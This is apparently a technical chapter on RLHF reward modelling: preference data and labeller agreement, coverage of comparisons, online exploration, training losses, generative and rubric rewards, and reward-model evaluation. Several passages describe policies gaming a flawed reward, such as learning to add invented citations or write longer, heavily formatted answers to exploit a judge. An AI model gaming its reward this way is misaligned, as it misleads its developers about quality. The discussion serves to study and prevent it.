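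Dropping near-ties distorts the reward gaps. Suppose 60% of labellers would pick A over B if they had to choose, which is a gap of 0.41 under the Bradley–Terry model, but 30% of all the labellers are unsure and would have split evenly. Discarding the unsure votes leaves 45 against 25, or 64% for A, and the gap becomes 0.59. A still beats B, but the size of the gap matters because policy optimisation weighs reward gaps against the KL penalty. Stretching all gaps by this much would have the same effect as cutting β by almost a third.

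### How often labellers agree

Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons. Xiong and colleagues put typical agreement between people at around 70%.

If two randomly chosen labellers agree 70% of the time, the highest accuracy a reward model can reach is between 70% and about 82%, depending on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. For a given pair, let m be the share of labellers who would pick the more popular response. The best possible reward model always predicts the popular choice, so it matches a randomly chosen labeller with probability m. Two random labellers agree with probability m² + (1 − m)². If m is the same for every pair, 70% agreement means that m is about 0.82, so the best model would score about 82%. If labellers are instead unanimous on 40% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, they also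 agree 70% of the time, but the best model would score only 70%.

Meta's data suggest that disagreement is spread very unevenly. The table shows how often its two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, matched the labeller's choice on their own test sets.

| Labeller's stated preference | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
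| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All comparisons | 63.2% | 64.5% |

The models do little better than chance on pairs where the labellers were choosing almost at random. Mistakes on such pairs matter little, since neither response is much worse than the other. The table also shows that leaving close pairs out of the test set can easily raise a reward model's measured accuracy without improving the model.

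Collecting more labels averages out random disagreement but not mistakes that every labeller makes. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", yet they often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work. If every labeller made the same mistake, they would agree perfectly and the reward model would learn the mistake.

### HelpSteer3-Preference

NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference is one of the largest recent public datasets of human preferences, with 40,476 comparisons. Its prompts come from ShareGPT and WildChat, two collections of real conversations with chatbots.

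| Subset | Comparisons | Source of prompts | Extra requirement for labellers | Agreement (weighted kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | WildChat | None | 0.896 |
| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | WildChat | Degree in a relevant subject | 0.894 |
| Code | 8,857 | ShareGPT | Work experience in software engineering | 0.897 |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | ShareGPT | Fluency in the language | 0.857 |

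Seventeen openly licensed models wrote the responses, with two different models answering each prompt. Many prompts include earlier turns of a conversation. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions judged the responses, with three to five people on each comparison. They could search the web but not consult a language model. Each person chose one of six grades, from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and justified the choice in one or two sentences. They could also mark both responses invalid, and one such vote removed the comparison.

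The team then kept the three grades closest to one another and rounded their average, dropping the comparison if those three differed by more than two points. Suppose five people give −2, −1, 1, 2 and 2. The team would keep 1, 2 and 2 and record the second response as better, although two of the five preferred the first. If the average rounded to zero, the team counted the comparison as a tie. They published the ties but did not train reward models on them.

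Weighted kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree, and it penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A value of 0.89 is very high, but the team calculated it after removing the outlying grades, so it describes the consistency of the finished dataset. Two labellers judging a new pair would probably agree less.

The grades also varied with the vendor that recruited the labellers. Labellers for the first three subsets, recruited by Scale AI, mostly gave grades near 2 or −2. Grades for the multilingual subset, whose labellers were recruited by the company Translated, clustered around zero. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained their labellers differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and so produced more similar responses. If the labellers' training caused the difference, a reward model fitted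 to the unadjusted grades will learn larger reward gaps for code than for Korean, even where the responses differ equally in quality.

### Do the pairs differ in the right ways?

High agreement does not guarantee coverage. A practitioner can apply the theorists' coverage condition by asking whether the pairs that people compared differ in the ways the optimised policy will differ from its starting point.

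In a simple case where each feature is either present or absent and the features vary independently, the uncertainty about the optimised policy's reward is proportional to

√(sum over features j of (change in how often the policy shows feature j)² / nⱼ)

where nⱼ is the number of pairs in which exactly one response has feature j.

Suppose a developer samples 10,000 pairs of responses from a reference policy that writes in a warm tone half the time and cites an invented source once in 10,000 responses. About 5,000 pairs differ in tone and about two differ in invented citations. If labellers happen to prefer the response with the invented citation in both pairs, the reward model may learn a bonus for invented citations. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, a bonus of 0.4 is enough for an exact optimiser to produce a policy that puts an invented citation in almost every response. If that policy also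 always writes warmly, the citations contribute 100 times as much uncertainty as the tone (√(1/2) against √(0.25/5,000)). The answer to the practitioner's question is therefore no for this dataset.

Sampling more pairs from the reference policy hardly helps, since ten times as many would include only about 20 useful ones. It works much better to change where the responses come from:

| Source of the two responses | Pairs out of 10,000 that differ in invented citations |
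|---|---|
| Both from the reference policy | 2 |
| Both from a policy that cites invented sources half the time | 5,000 |
| Both from a policy that always does so | 0 |
| One from the reference policy, one from the policy that always does so | 9,999 |

A developer can't fill in such a table in advance, because nobody knows what the optimiser will exploit until it does. But the developer can train a trial policy against a first reward model, see how the policy's responses change, and check whether people ever compared responses that differ in those ways.

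Anthropic ran into a coverage problem of this kind. To find its models' weaknesses, it had crowdworkers provoke harmful responses and choose the more harmful of two, which then became part of the conversation. The data contained plenty of bad behaviour but few thoughtful replies to harmful requests. Policies trained early in the project gave the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive, such as telling users who expressed any displeasure to seek therapy. Bai and colleagues concluded that the policy's harmlessness scores had risen to the top of the range found in the comparisons, where the reward model had little data to learn from. They recommended asking people to choose the best response instead.

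### Weekly rounds at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic collected comparisons in rounds to address the shortage of high-scoring responses. The team trained the best policy it could, had crowdworkers use it, mixed their new comparisons with the old ones, and trained a new reward model and policy. It repeated this roughly once a week for about five weeks. The helpfulness data had three parts: 44,000 comparisons from an initial model, 52,000 from best-of-n sampling (usually with n = 16), and 22,000 from the successive RLHF policies. The final reward model was 74%, 70% and 67% accurate on the respective test sets, which fits the idea that better responses are harder to tell apart.

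RLHF tends to make a policy's responses less varied, so two samples from the latest policy may be very similar. Bai and colleagues partly avoided this by deploying several versions of the policy at once.

They also trained two 52-billion-parameter policies with the same settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One policy's comparisons all came from the initial model, and the other's came in equal parts from the three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, so the source of the comparisons mattered even when their number was fixed. The experiment doesn't show how much the weekly updates contributed, since a third of the mixture came from best-of-n sampling with an early reward model. Bai and colleagues also suspect that their crowdworkers got better at the job over time, which would have favoured the later data.

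Meta did the same on a larger scale for Llama 2, collecting about 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches and training five successive RLHF versions. *Llama 2* explains that a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on the policy's responses as the policy changes, so Meta collected comparisons on its latest models before each new round of tuning. It also kept about 1.5 million comparisons from public datasets in the training mixture because it had seen no harm from them.

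In one round, Meta trained the third version only on responses sampled from the second, and it became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta fixed this by training later versions on the best responses from all earlier ones. Both projects are several years old and may not reflect what these companies do now.

### Updating the reward model without new labels

Collecting new labels for every round is expensive and slow, so several recent methods update the reward model during policy training without further human input.

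*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reuses the original comparisons. It retrains the reward model as the policy changes, giving more weight to comparisons whose responses the current policy is more likely to produce. This improved results on summarisation and chat. But reweighting doesn't add new comparisons, and in the example with invented citations it would put nearly all the weight on two votes.

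Other methods create new training pairs automatically. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) alternates between improving the policy and training the reward model on comparisons of the policy's outputs. *Cooper* (2025) updates both models in every training step, but its reward model also takes a reference answer as input, so the method suits questions that the developer already has reference answers for.

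*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tries to make such updates require little enough computation to run at every step. Its method, R2M, gives the reward model the policy's internal representation of each response. After each policy update, R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to a prompt, treats the higher-scoring one as preferred, and trains only a small part of the reward model on the pair. The table compares R2M with a frozen reward model and with a simpler method that updates only the final scoring layer. All three used RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt.

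| Reward model during training | Win rate in chat (8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3) | Win rate in summarisation (2.8-billion-parameter Pythia) |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 30.2% | 75.3% |
| Scoring layer updated | 31.8% | 66.9% |
| R2M | 38.2% | 81.6% |

R2M did best on both tasks, while updating the scoring layer alone made the summaries worse than leaving the reward model frozen. That failure is not very surprising, because the reward model was being trained on its own ratings. If it overrates a response, that response becomes the "preferred" one in the next training pair. R2M has the same weakness in principle, so its gains presumably come from the extra information in the policy's internal states. Its reward model's accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback comparisons also rose from 72.3% to 78.6% in the LLaMA experiment. But GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, and a GPT-4 model also judges the chat benchmark,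 so these results are better evidence of agreement with GPT-4 than with people.

### Choosing comparisons deliberately

When people do provide new labels, someone still has to decide which responses they see. Theorists usually recommend deliberate exploration, which means looking for comparisons whose outcome is uncertain and would affect the choice of policy. The online algorithm of Xiong and colleagues uses two policies for this. Each round has three steps:

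1. Fit a reward to all the comparisons so far and ask the planning oracle for the best policy under it. This is the main policy.
2. Choose a second policy, the "enhancer", whose responses differ from the main policy's in ways that earlier pairs tested least. The enhancer may move away from the main policy only as long as β times the KL divergence between them is no larger than the uncertainty it explores.
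3. For each of m prompts, draw one response from each policy and have people compare them.

If the reward is linear in d known features, about d²/(γ²ε²) comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors, are enough for one of the main policies to come within ε of the best possible policy. As before, γ is the slope of the logistic curve at the largest allowed reward gap. The guarantee needs no initial dataset with good coverage, which is an advance on the offline theorems, but it does need about d log d rounds. With 4,096 features, that is roughly 44,000 rounds, or more than 800 years at Anthropic's weekly pace. This is an upper limit, and fewer rounds may well be enough, but the theorem doesn't explain why three or five rounds help.

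Xiong and colleagues tested a version of the algorithm on a 3-billion-parameter model, with a 13-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers. The online method began with 25,000 comparisons and collected 52,000 more over three rounds. The offline methods had all 77,000 from the start. The online method replaced the oracle with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a policy to comparisons without a separate reward model.

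| Method | Average reward, familiar prompts | Average reward, unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 2.15 | 1.71 |
| Offline, with a learned reward model labelling new responses | 2.59 | 2.41 |
| Online, three rounds | 2.67 | 2.46 |

The online method performed best, but on familiar prompts the second offline method achieved about 85% of its gain over offline DPO without any new labels from the stand-in. The experiment also did not test the enhancer, because the second response in each pair came from the reference policy, an option that Xiong and colleagues recommend when the initial data already have good coverage. In a larger experiment, they used best-of-8 sampling from the main policy, which selects for high scores rather than uncertain ones.

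Some theorists doubt that deliberate exploration is necessary. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) compare a response from the current best policy with one from the reference policy in each round. They prove that the total shortfall grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. This works because the KL penalty keeps the optimal policy from giving zero probability to any response the reference policy can produce. But when rewards lie between 0 and 1, their bound contains the factor exp(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, it is about 5 × 10²¹, too large for the guarantee to be useful.

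Deliberate exploration can also fail. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) gives an example with one good response and two equally bad ones. An existing algorithm that favours responses with uncertain rewards may fail to try the good response at first. It then keeps sampling the bad ones because their rewards relative to the good one are still uncertain. Since it draws both responses from the same policy, it keeps comparing the bad ones with each other, which doesn't reduce that uncertainty. If rewards are at most 1 and β is 0.1, there is at least a 16% chance that this continues for about 11,000 rounds. Always comparing against a fixed reference policy can fail too, because a poor reference policy loses almost every time and those results provide little information. Li and Yan instead compare responses from successive policies,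 and prove that this avoids the exponential delay in a simplified setting without prompts.

In practice, developers mostly use simpler methods than these. They sample from the latest policy and, as *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) observes, usually rely on its randomness to produce informative pairs. But Anthropic deployed several versions of its policy at once, and Meta paired different variants of its model. Both got some of the contrast that Li and Yan recommend, without calculating uncertainty.

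*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the best evidence that developers are missing something. It compares four ways of collecting up to 200,000 comparisons for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. The first collected them all at the start, the second retrained the reward model and the policy from scratch after every 25,600 comparisons, and the third updated both after every 64. The fourth also updated both after every 64, but chose pairs of responses for their uncertainty. To measure this, the reward model had 100 additional small networks that each made their own prediction. The policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and the algorithm picked the pair on which those predictions varied most. When a prompt asked for the sentiment of a remark about drinking water, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.",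 and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

The uncertainty-guided method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the result of collecting 200,000 at the start. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons, but this extends fitted curves well beyond their data. The tenfold saving was measured, but it would be hard to reproduce with human labellers. Reaching 20,000 comparisons in batches of 64 takes more than 300 updates, while data vendors deliver in weekly batches and schedule their labellers weeks ahead. The labeller in these experiments was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which answered immediately and followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. The same model judged the final policies, so any policy that had learned to exploit the model's flaws would have counted as an improvement.

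## Training the reward model

Once a developer has comparisons, they train a network to predict them. The core procedure takes only a few lines of code, but several small choices affect how well the model ranks responses and what its scores mean.

### One training step

A layer called the scalar head produces a reward model's score. The network computes an internal representation at each token of the prompt and response, but the head normally uses only the one at the end-of-response token. These networks process text from left to right, so no earlier token's representation can reflect the whole response.

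For each comparison, the model scores both responses, and training reduces the loss

loss = −log σ(r̂(x, y⁺) − r̂(x, y⁻))

Here y⁺ is the response the labeller preferred and y⁻ is the other one. The loss is the negative log of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model assigns to the labeller's choice, so minimising it over a dataset is maximum-likelihood estimation.

Suppose the preferred response scores 1.5 and the other scores 0.5. The gap is 1, so the model predicted the labeller's choice with a probability of 73%. The slope of the loss is 1 − 0.73 = 0.27, and the update raises the first score and lowers the second with that weight. The weight depends on how surprising the answer was:

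| Score gap in favour of the labeller's choice | Predicted probability of that choice | Loss | Weight of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| −3 | 5% | 3.05 | 0.95 |

With a gap of 1, the head's weights η move in the direction of φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻), scaled by 0.27 and the learning rate. The error also passes back through the network and changes φ. Pairs that the model ranks badly wrong have the most influence, which helps correct the model's mistakes but does harm when the label is wrong.

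Lambert points out that maximising the average log-probability is not the same as maximising the average probability. If 70% of labellers prefer A to B, the loss is lowest at a reward gap of 0.85, where the model predicts a 70% preference for A. Maximising the average probability would push the gap towards infinity, because the average keeps rising as the predicted preference for A approaches 100%.

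### Starting model, epochs and batches

In December 2024, half of the top 30 reward models on the RewardBench leaderboard were trained from a model in Meta's Llama 3 family. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) compared this common choice with alternatives by training reward models from 40 chat models with up to 10.3 billion parameters. Among models of similar size, the best alternative beat the Llama 3 model by 3% to 14%. Models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families did consistently well.

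A reward model's performance also depends on the stage of training its starting model has reached. A reward model trained from the pretrained version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 72.9. The score rose to 84.2 with a supervised fine-tuned version from the Tülu 3 project, but further alignment training of the starting model lowered performance by 3% to 5%. A supervised fine-tuned model may therefore be a better starting point than one that has also been through alignment training.

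General benchmarks help only a little in choosing a base model for a reward model. Ahrabian and colleagues found that scores on many of these benchmarks correlate with reward-model performance at 0.8 or above, but the top few models on a benchmark often do not make the best reward models. Developers who care about small differences in performance still have to train reward models from several base models and compare them.

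Most developers train a reward model for one epoch (a single pass through the data) because more passes tend to cause overfitting. The network has billions of parameters and typically trains on tens of thousands of comparisons, so it can memorise many of the labels. The loss makes overfitting worse because, once the model ranks every training pair correctly, doubling all its scores always lowers the loss further. The gaps between scores can therefore grow without limit. Practitioners limit this growth by stopping training early, and theorists rule it out by capping the size of the weights.

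Ahrabian and colleagues trained on HelpSteer2-Preference, a smaller predecessor of HelpSteer3-Preference. At 64 comparisons per update, one epoch took fewer than 150 updates. They saved the model every 20 updates and kept the version with the highest accuracy on held-out comparisons. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so this rule can fail to detect that the gaps between scores have become too large, a problem that the loss on held-out comparisons would show.

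Training on rankings of several responses can also lead to overfitting. When a labeller ranks nine responses, each one appears in eight of the 36 resulting pairs. If a developer shuffles those pairs into the dataset, a single epoch trains on every response eight times. Ouyang and colleagues avoided this for InstructGPT by putting all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch and averaging their losses. The network then needs to process each response only once, which takes nine passes instead of 72. Averaging also stops long rankings from dominating training, since nine responses produce six times as many pairs as four.

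### Preference strength and ratings

The basic loss ignores how much better the labeller thought the preferred response was. Meta tried to use this information in Llama 2 by subtracting a margin m from the score gap:

loss = −log σ(r̂(x, y⁺) − r̂(x, y⁻) − m)

The margin is larger for stronger preferences, so the model must score those responses further apart to reach the same loss. But the score gap then no longer corresponds to the share of labellers who preferred each response. If 70% of labellers prefer A and every vote has a margin of 1, the loss is lowest at a gap of 1.43, which implies an 81% preference for A under the Bradley–Terry model. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because its benefit shrank as training scaled up.

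Wang and colleagues used a scaled loss for the reward models they trained on HelpSteer3-Preference, after earlier work had found it better than both the basic loss and the margin. It multiplies each comparison's loss by the strength of the preference, so "much better" counts three times as much as "slightly better". If everyone gives the same grade, the best gap stays at 0.85. If the 70% who prefer A say "much better" and the 30% who prefer B say "slightly better", the best gap becomes 1.95. This may well be closer to what a developer wants, but it combines how many people prefer A with how strongly they do.

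In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) try to infer preference strength without asking labellers for it. People often decide faster when their preference is strong, so the method can rank comparisons by response time. It ranks them within groups from the same labeller, because some people are slower than others. If a labeller answered three comparisons in 1.2, 1.7 and 2.3 seconds, training pushes the model to score the chosen response higher in all three, with the largest score gap in the first and the smallest in the last. When a group contains only one comparison, the loss reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

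In simulations, ResponseRank matched the standard method using 61% to 83% of the data. The response times were synthetic and the scorer was a tiny network, so this doesn't show that timing real labellers would help. In their language-model experiments, Kaufmann and colleagues inferred preference strength from agreement between labellers.

A more direct approach is to have people rate each response separately, then train the model to predict the ratings by minimising the squared error. Ahrabian and colleagues trained theirs for two epochs. For the HelpSteer2 dataset, labellers rated several attributes, including correctness, coherence and verbosity. The head outputs one number for each attribute, and the developer chooses weights to combine them into a reward. Having separate scores makes the reward easier to interpret and adjust, and such models have topped RewardBench at times. However,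 raters have to use the scale consistently, whereas in a comparison they only have to tell which response is better.

Outcome reward models also learn from single responses, each labelled by whether it reached the correct answer. At every token, the model estimates the probability that the response will reach that answer. Process reward models score each step of the reasoning instead. Both are for tasks like mathematics, and Lambert describes outcome reward models as a fairly niche subject.

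### Scores for different prompts

Labellers normally compare two responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change the loss, even if the constant differs between prompts. Suppose a reward model gives scores of 6 and 5 to two poems written for one prompt, and 1 and −2 to a correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem. Subtracting 10 from both poems' scores would fit the comparisons equally well. The fact that the worse poem scores higher than the correct solution is therefore not evidence that it is a better response.

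The source of these constants is easiest to see in a linear model. A feature such as the length of the prompt is identical for both responses, so it cancels out of φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻) and training never changes its weight. The weight keeps its initial value, which affects every score. In a neural network, training on responses also shifts the constants as a side effect.

Zhu and colleagues require the reward weights to add up to zero. In the simplest case, with a single prompt and a separate weight for each response, this leaves only one solution as long as a chain of comparisons connects all the responses. They also note that their results extend to comparisons of responses to different prompts. Such comparisons would fix each prompt's constant relative to the others, though labellers might find it hard to compare responses as different as a poem and a proof.

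The constants don't affect the policy that a planning oracle would return. In the Gibbs formula, they multiply every response's weight and Z(x) by the same factor, which cancels. They don't affect best-of-n sampling either. But they do distort comparisons of scores across prompts. If a developer keeps every response that scores above 2 for further training, the cut-off may mostly select prompts with high constants.

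Developers often centre the reward model's scores by subtracting an overall average. This makes the scores easier to read but keeps the differences between prompts. To remove those differences, developers have to subtract from each score the average score of several responses to the same prompt.

Scores have a unit as well as a zero point. In a Bradley–Terry model, the unit depends on how much labellers disagree, since a gap of 1 always means that the higher-scoring response has a 73% chance of being preferred. If labellers disagree more about medical answers than about jokes, the gaps between medical answers will be smaller, even if the differences between those answers matter more. Dividing all scores by their standard deviation s is equivalent to multiplying the KL penalty coefficient β by s, so a developer who normalises the scores may also need to change β.

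### Where practice departs from the theory

The error bound of Zhu and colleagues assumes fixed features, but developers normally train the features too. The bound depends on √(d/n), which is about 0.25 for 64,832 comparisons if d counts only the 4,096 weights of a scalar head. If d counts all 7 billion parameters of the network, √(d/n) is about 330 and the bound is uninformative. Reward models trained this way still work reasonably well, so the number of trainable parameters must be a poor guide to how much data they need. The results on starting models suggest that the quality of the features matters a great deal.

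A scalar reward model may also be unable to represent the true reward. It judges a response in one pass through the network, and it can't run a program or work through a long calculation. If quality depends on whether a proof is valid, some error may remain no matter how many comparisons people make.

There may not be a single true reward. Suppose 60% of labellers like detail and give a long, a medium and a short answer rewards of 4, 2 and 0. The other 40% like brevity and give them 0, 2 and 4. Each group follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Together, they prefer long to medium 58% of the time, and medium to short just as often. A reward function that matches both figures predicts that long beats short 65% of the time, but the true figure is 60%. No single set of rewards fits all three figures, and the best fit still gives the highest reward to long answers, which 40% of labellers like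 least. Filtering out comparisons on which labellers disagree widely, as NVIDIA did for HelpSteer3-Preference, may remove some of the evidence that people want different things.

Splitting rankings into pairs is another departure, though a fairly harmless one. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to whole rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which a person picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on:

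P(ranking) = the product, over positions k, of exp(reward of the response in position k) / (sum of exp(reward) over the responses in position k and below)

If three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the first is ranked top with a probability of 67%, and the second then beats the third with a probability of 73%. The correct ranking therefore has a probability of 49%. Splitting the ranking into pairs treats it as three independent comparisons with probabilities of 73%, 88% and 73%, which multiply to 47%. The comparisons aren't independent, because a ranking cannot place A above B, B above C and C above A.

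Fitting whole rankings is more efficient on a large dataset, but the difference is modest in the simplest case, where all the responses are equally good and each has its own weight. In that case, the formulas of Zhu and colleagues imply that splitting rankings into pairs requires about 6% more rankings for the same accuracy with four responses, and about 14% more with nine. Their guarantees for finite datasets instead favour splitting, because the error bound for full rankings contains an extra factor of K², where K is the number of responses. This factor is 81 for nine responses, but they suspect that it comes from a loose proof. The Starling models, an early open family trained with RLHF, used the full-ranking loss.

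### Generative reward models

Some newer reward models write out an assessment before giving a score. In the simplest version, a developer gives an existing language model two responses, along with instructions for judging them, and asks for a verdict. Developers can also train a model to judge responses. Wang and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning, using the human preferences in HelpSteer3-Preference to determine which judgements to reward. Their first attempt, with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, failed, and they switched to a 49-billion-parameter model that already reasoned before answering.

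The table compares this approach with a scalar model trained on the same comparisons. It shows accuracy on RM-Bench, a test in which many of the incorrect responses contain only small errors.

| Category | Scalar | Generative |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 73.6% | 73.7% |
| Mathematics | 82.7% | 91.4% |
| Code | 66.1% | 75.0% |
| Safety | 91.4% | 90.6% |
| Overall | 78.5% | 82.7% |

The two started from different language models, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference. But almost all the improvement is in mathematics and code, where a judge can work through the problem, which fits the suspicion that a single pass is too limited for some rewards. Performance did not really improve in chat, where developers most need a learned reward because there is often no answer to check against.

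Wang and colleagues estimate that a written judgement from a generative reward model takes more than 100 times as much computation as a scalar score. Averaging 32 judgements raised the best RM-Bench result from 84.2% to 85.5%, but doing this for each episode in an InstructGPT-sized run of 256,000 episodes would require about 8 million judgements. They recommend generative reward models mainly for small evaluations.

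When the reward model is a trained generative model, the developer still collects comparisons and fits the model to them, and labellers' shared mistakes still end up in the reward. But the developer no longer fits the model by maximum likelihood, so the theorems about the maximum-likelihood estimate don't apply.

### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good response to a particular prompt. A judge model scores the response on each criterion, and a weighted average of the scores becomes the reward.

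*Rubric-Arrow* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trains both the model that writes the rubrics and the judge model that applies them. The models first learn to imitate existing rubrics and judgements produced by GPT-5-mini. Reinforcement learning then alternates between the two, using only human or AI preferences between pairs of responses. The rubric writer is rewarded when its rubric leads the judge to score the preferred response higher, and the judge is rewarded when its scores agree with the preference.

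Yes-or-no criteria often produce ties, since two decent responses may both meet every criterion. Rubric-Arrow instead scores each criterion by the judge's probability of "true" minus its probability of "false". If the probability of "true" on a criterion is 99% for one response and 80% for another, the responses score 0.98 and 0.60 instead of 1 each. On one test, this method correctly resolved 98 of 140 ties and preserved 305 of 312 decisions that were already correct.

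The 8-billion-parameter system averaged 73.1 on a set of reward-model tests, compared with 71.7 for the best earlier rubric model and 69.3 without the reinforcement learning. Jiang and colleagues also used it to train a 7-billion-parameter policy, whose average benchmark score rose from 56.1 to 65.4. Training the same policy with a scalar reward model from the Skywork family raised its score to 63.0. Training the rubric system still uses comparisons, but rewards it only for ordering the responses correctly. The developer can therefore no longer use the Bradley–Terry formula to convert a score gap of 0.2 into a share of votes.

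In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) construct a reward without using comparisons. Before the policy is trained, GPT-5 writes a rubric for each prompt, and another model writes small programs that check explicit requirements such as a word limit. A judge model then applies the rubric and separately gives the whole response a mark out of 10. In their tests of response ranking, the reward is the unweighted average of the available scores. A response that scores 0.88 on the rubric, passes every check and gets 7 out of 10 overall receives (0.88 + 1 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.86.

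This raised one judge model's score on RewardBench 2 from 66.3 to 78.1, and a stronger judge's from 80.0 to 85.1. But scalar models are still competitive. An 8-billion-parameter scalar model from the Skywork family that the Rufus-Air team used scores 84.1 on the same test and needs far less computation per response. On RM-Bench, it beats the stronger judge's system by 92.8 to 91.1.

With the method of Weng and colleagues, the developer doesn't collect preferences or fit a reward model. Human preferences probably still affect the reward through the training of GPT-5 and the judge, but the developer has much less control over whose preferences those were.

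Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *MatrixReward* that rubric scores are hard to compare across prompts when there is no reference answer, because a judge may apply a different standard to each prompt even though each criterion has a stated meaning. Their method samples eight responses to a prompt and has a judge compare every pair on each criterion. It then gives the highest rewards to the responses whose win rates are closest to the best seen on every criterion.

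Policies trained this way averaged 63.02 on four benchmarks, against 56.09 for the best method that scored responses one at a time. When Shen and colleagues built the same kind of reward from separate scores, the average was 57.86, so most of the gain came from comparing responses directly. The method takes a lot of computation because eight responses form 28 pairs, so a rubric with five criteria requires 140 judgements, compared with 40 for separate scores. A version that judged all the criteria at once needed fewer judgements and still averaged 62.23. However, the same judge model provided the rewards and scored the benchmarks, so part of the improvement may be a better fit to that model's preferences. A purely relative reward also gives no indication when all eight responses are poor.

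### Programmatic checkers

For some tasks, a program can calculate the reward. Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026), in *Mellum 2 Technical Report*, describe a 12-billion-parameter coding model from JetBrains that went through reinforcement learning without a trained reward model. Their reason was that noise in such a model could overwhelm the training signal. They trained two versions, each on about 260,000 prompts:

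| Type of task | How the system calculates the reward |
|---|---|
| Realistic coding tasks | Share of unit tests passed |
| Mathematics | Comparison with the known answer |
| Structured output | Check against a required format |
| Office tasks with software tools | Comparison of the final state with the correct one |

The system gives zero to any response it cannot score, but tries again if the checker itself has failed, so that the policy doesn't lose reward for server faults. A language model also grades some free-form answers, so even this pipeline doesn't rely entirely on fixed rules.

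A purely programmatic reward eliminates the first stage as theorists describe it, with its comparisons, labeller disagreement and estimation error. But the shortfall formula measures reward error against what people want, and a checker's rewards can differ from that even when it applies its own criteria correctly. A program that passes nine of ten tests earns 0.9, even if the failed test was the only one for security. Correct marking can also encourage behaviour that the developers don't want. Kojic and colleagues found that too much training on multiple-choice questions could make the model worse at following instructions, so they limited the number of these questions.

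Human labellers and automatic checkers can also judge programs by different criteria. NVIDIA told its labellers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A scalar model trained only on their code comparisons was right 54.8% of the time on JudgeBench's coding problems, where only correctness counts and guessing would score 50%. Wang and colleagues suggest the labelling instructions may be why. A unit test, by contrast, doesn't measure readability, so it would give full marks to correct code that other programmers couldn't maintain.

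## Testing the reward model before using it

A developer who has trained or downloaded one or more reward models has to decide whether any is good enough to train a policy on. The table lists four common tests, from least to most resource-intensive.

| Test | Procedure | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | Count how often the model scores the preferred response higher, on comparisons left out of training | Minutes of computation | Prompts and responses unlike those in the dataset |
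| Public benchmark | Do the same on a standard set of responses | About 8 minutes for an 8-billion-parameter model on RewardBench 2 | The developer's own prompts and policy |
| Best-of-n trial | Sample n responses per prompt, keep the top-scoring one and grade it | n responses per prompt, plus grading | The size of the gaps between scores |
| Short optimisation run | Train a policy briefly and have independent raters compare it with the starting policy | A training run, plus ratings | Faults that optimisation finds only later |

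Independent raters are people or models that had no part in producing the reward. Researchers often use a model. For example, *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) reports results on six reward-model benchmarks, then the trained policies' win rates on two automatically judged chat benchmarks. Using a model is much cheaper than hiring people, but it will not reveal biases that the judge shares with the reward model.

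### What accuracy can hide

The shortfall formula depends on the reward error on the comparison policy's responses and on the trained policy's responses. Held-out accuracy does not directly measure either error, because the test pairs usually come from the same source as the training pairs.

An average score can also hide a systematic fault. RM-Bench divides its pairs into easy, normal and hard, and in the hard pairs the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists results for a 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, which was right on 88.9% of easy pairs, 71.9% of normal pairs and 42.1% of hard pairs. Its average was 67.6%, but on hard pairs it did worse than random guessing. A policy trained on this model could probably gain reward by writing longer, more heavily formatted answers. Newer models do much better on hard pairs, and an 8-billion-parameter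 model from the second Skywork series gets 86.5% of them right.

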